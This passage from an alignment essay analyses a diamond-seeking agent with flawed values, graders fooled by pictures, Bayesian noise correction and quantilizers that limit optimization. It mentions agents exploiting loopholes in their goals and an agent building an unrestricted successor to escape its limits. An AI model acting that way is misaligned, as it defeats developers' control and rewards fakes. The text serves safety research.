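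A diamond-seeking agent could find a loophole in its idea of a diamond while trying to work more efficiently. Defenders of self-correction doubt that it would look for fakes, because it earned rewards in training by making diamonds and so would think about better ways to make them. But if it finds a process that saves energy and adds impurities, it has to decide whether the product is still a diamond. If its idea of a diamond is too broad, it will adopt the process and believe that it has made an improvement.

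The agent could instead treat its learned values as an estimate of what people want. An error in its values would then be another kind of noise, which the agent could allow for or reduce by asking people. This only helps if the agent thinks it might have made the mistake, because an agent that is certain the fakes are diamonds has no reason to ask.

The agent's values have to come from training, which also involves a fallible grader. When a reader asked how the mother could make her child care about hard work itself, Turner answered that such people exist, so it must be possible, and suggested giving praise and sweets when the child works hard. But she then has to recognize hard work. Similarly, if an agent shows its camera a picture of diamonds and developers reward it because they mistake the picture for real diamonds, the agent may learn to value pictures.

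Grading is easier, though, when the grader is used only in training, because it then has to evaluate only what the agent does in training. If the agent's goal is a high score from the grader, the grader has to evaluate every plan the agent ever considers. The advantage of using the grader only in training depends on the agent applying its values to new situations as its developers intended.

### Does correcting the correction ever end?

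An agent that corrects its estimates for noise may misjudge how large the noise is. If it corrects for that error too, it may misjudge the second correction, and so on. Bayes' rule avoids this endless series of corrections by including every layer of doubt in one calculation, as with a hierarchical prior.

Suppose true values have mean 0 and variance 1, and the agent estimates a plan's value at 3. It thinks the noise variance is equally likely to be 1 or 4. Bayes' rule, applied as in the earlier examples with an unknown variance, gives a forecast of 0.86 for the plan's true value.

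Suppose the agent also doubts the figure of 50 percent and thinks 90 percent is equally likely to be right. For a single plan, it can use the average of the two, 70 percent, which raises its forecast to 1.04. It can average over further doubts in the same way. The earlier proof that a Bayesian agent's average disappointment is zero holds for any number of layers of doubt, provided the whole model is right.

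More layers don't help if the truth isn't among the possibilities the agent considers. If the noise variance is really 100, the agent should forecast only 0.03, but it can't reach that figure by adjusting the probabilities it gives to variances of 1 and 4. A vague suspicion that it has overlooked something doesn't help either, because to use that suspicion in its forecast, the agent has to guess how likely the oversight is and what effect it would have.

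An agent can replace some of this guesswork with a record of past results, as it can when it needs a shrinkage factor. However, the record may not apply to new kinds of plan, and it can't help the agent avoid a first mistake that is also irreversible. The agent also can't use the record to discover that its values are mistaken if it judges its results by those same values. For example, an agent that counts fakes as diamonds will record every batch of fakes as a success.

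### Limiting how hard the agent optimizes

Developers could instead limit how strongly the agent selects plans, and base the limit on how reliable its goal has proved. One proposal does this with a quantilizer, a program that takes a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those a person might suggest, and chooses at random from the highest-scoring fraction q.

No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original distribution. If misleading plans would cost c on average among ordinary plans, they therefore cost at most c/q after selection. In the earlier example, one plan in 1,000 was misleading and worth −10, so c is 0.01. If the agent chooses from the top tenth, these plans cost it at most 0.1 on average. The table shows the overall effect for different values of q:

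| Fraction of plans the agent chooses from | Average value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| All | −0.01 |
| Top 10% | 1.64 |
| Top 3% | 1.87 |
| Top 1% | 1.43 |
| Top 0.1% | −10.00 |

To set q, developers would have people judge plans that weren't used to teach the agent its goal, and compare these judgements with the agent's scores. The closer the match, the smaller q can be. In a more elaborate version, the agent considers every goal consistent with the measured error, and picks the distribution of plans with the best worst case across those goals. That distribution sometimes leaves out the highest-scoring plans, because their scores are too unreliable.

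This approach protects against mistaken values as well as noisy forecasts, because people judge the plans by their own values. The agent doesn't have to recognize its mistakes. But the limit doesn't make its forecasts accurate, so the agent still overrates any misleading plan it happens to choose.

Rare errors are hard to measure. If one plan in 1,000 is misleading, a test of 100 plans will miss the problem nine times in ten. If developers test 100 plans and find none misleading, they can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below 3 percent. At that rate c would be 0.3, and the average loss from choosing from the top tenth could be as high as 3. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, they would need to test about 3,000 plans and find none misleading. The tests also have to cover the kinds of plan the agent will choose from, and people have to be able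 to judge those plans correctly.

One reader of *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* describes quantilizing as an adjustable trade-off between capability and safety, and adds that the distribution of plans still needs a source. Developers may be tempted to favour capability, because an agent with strict limits will be less useful. An agent that is free to build other agents might also build one without those limits.
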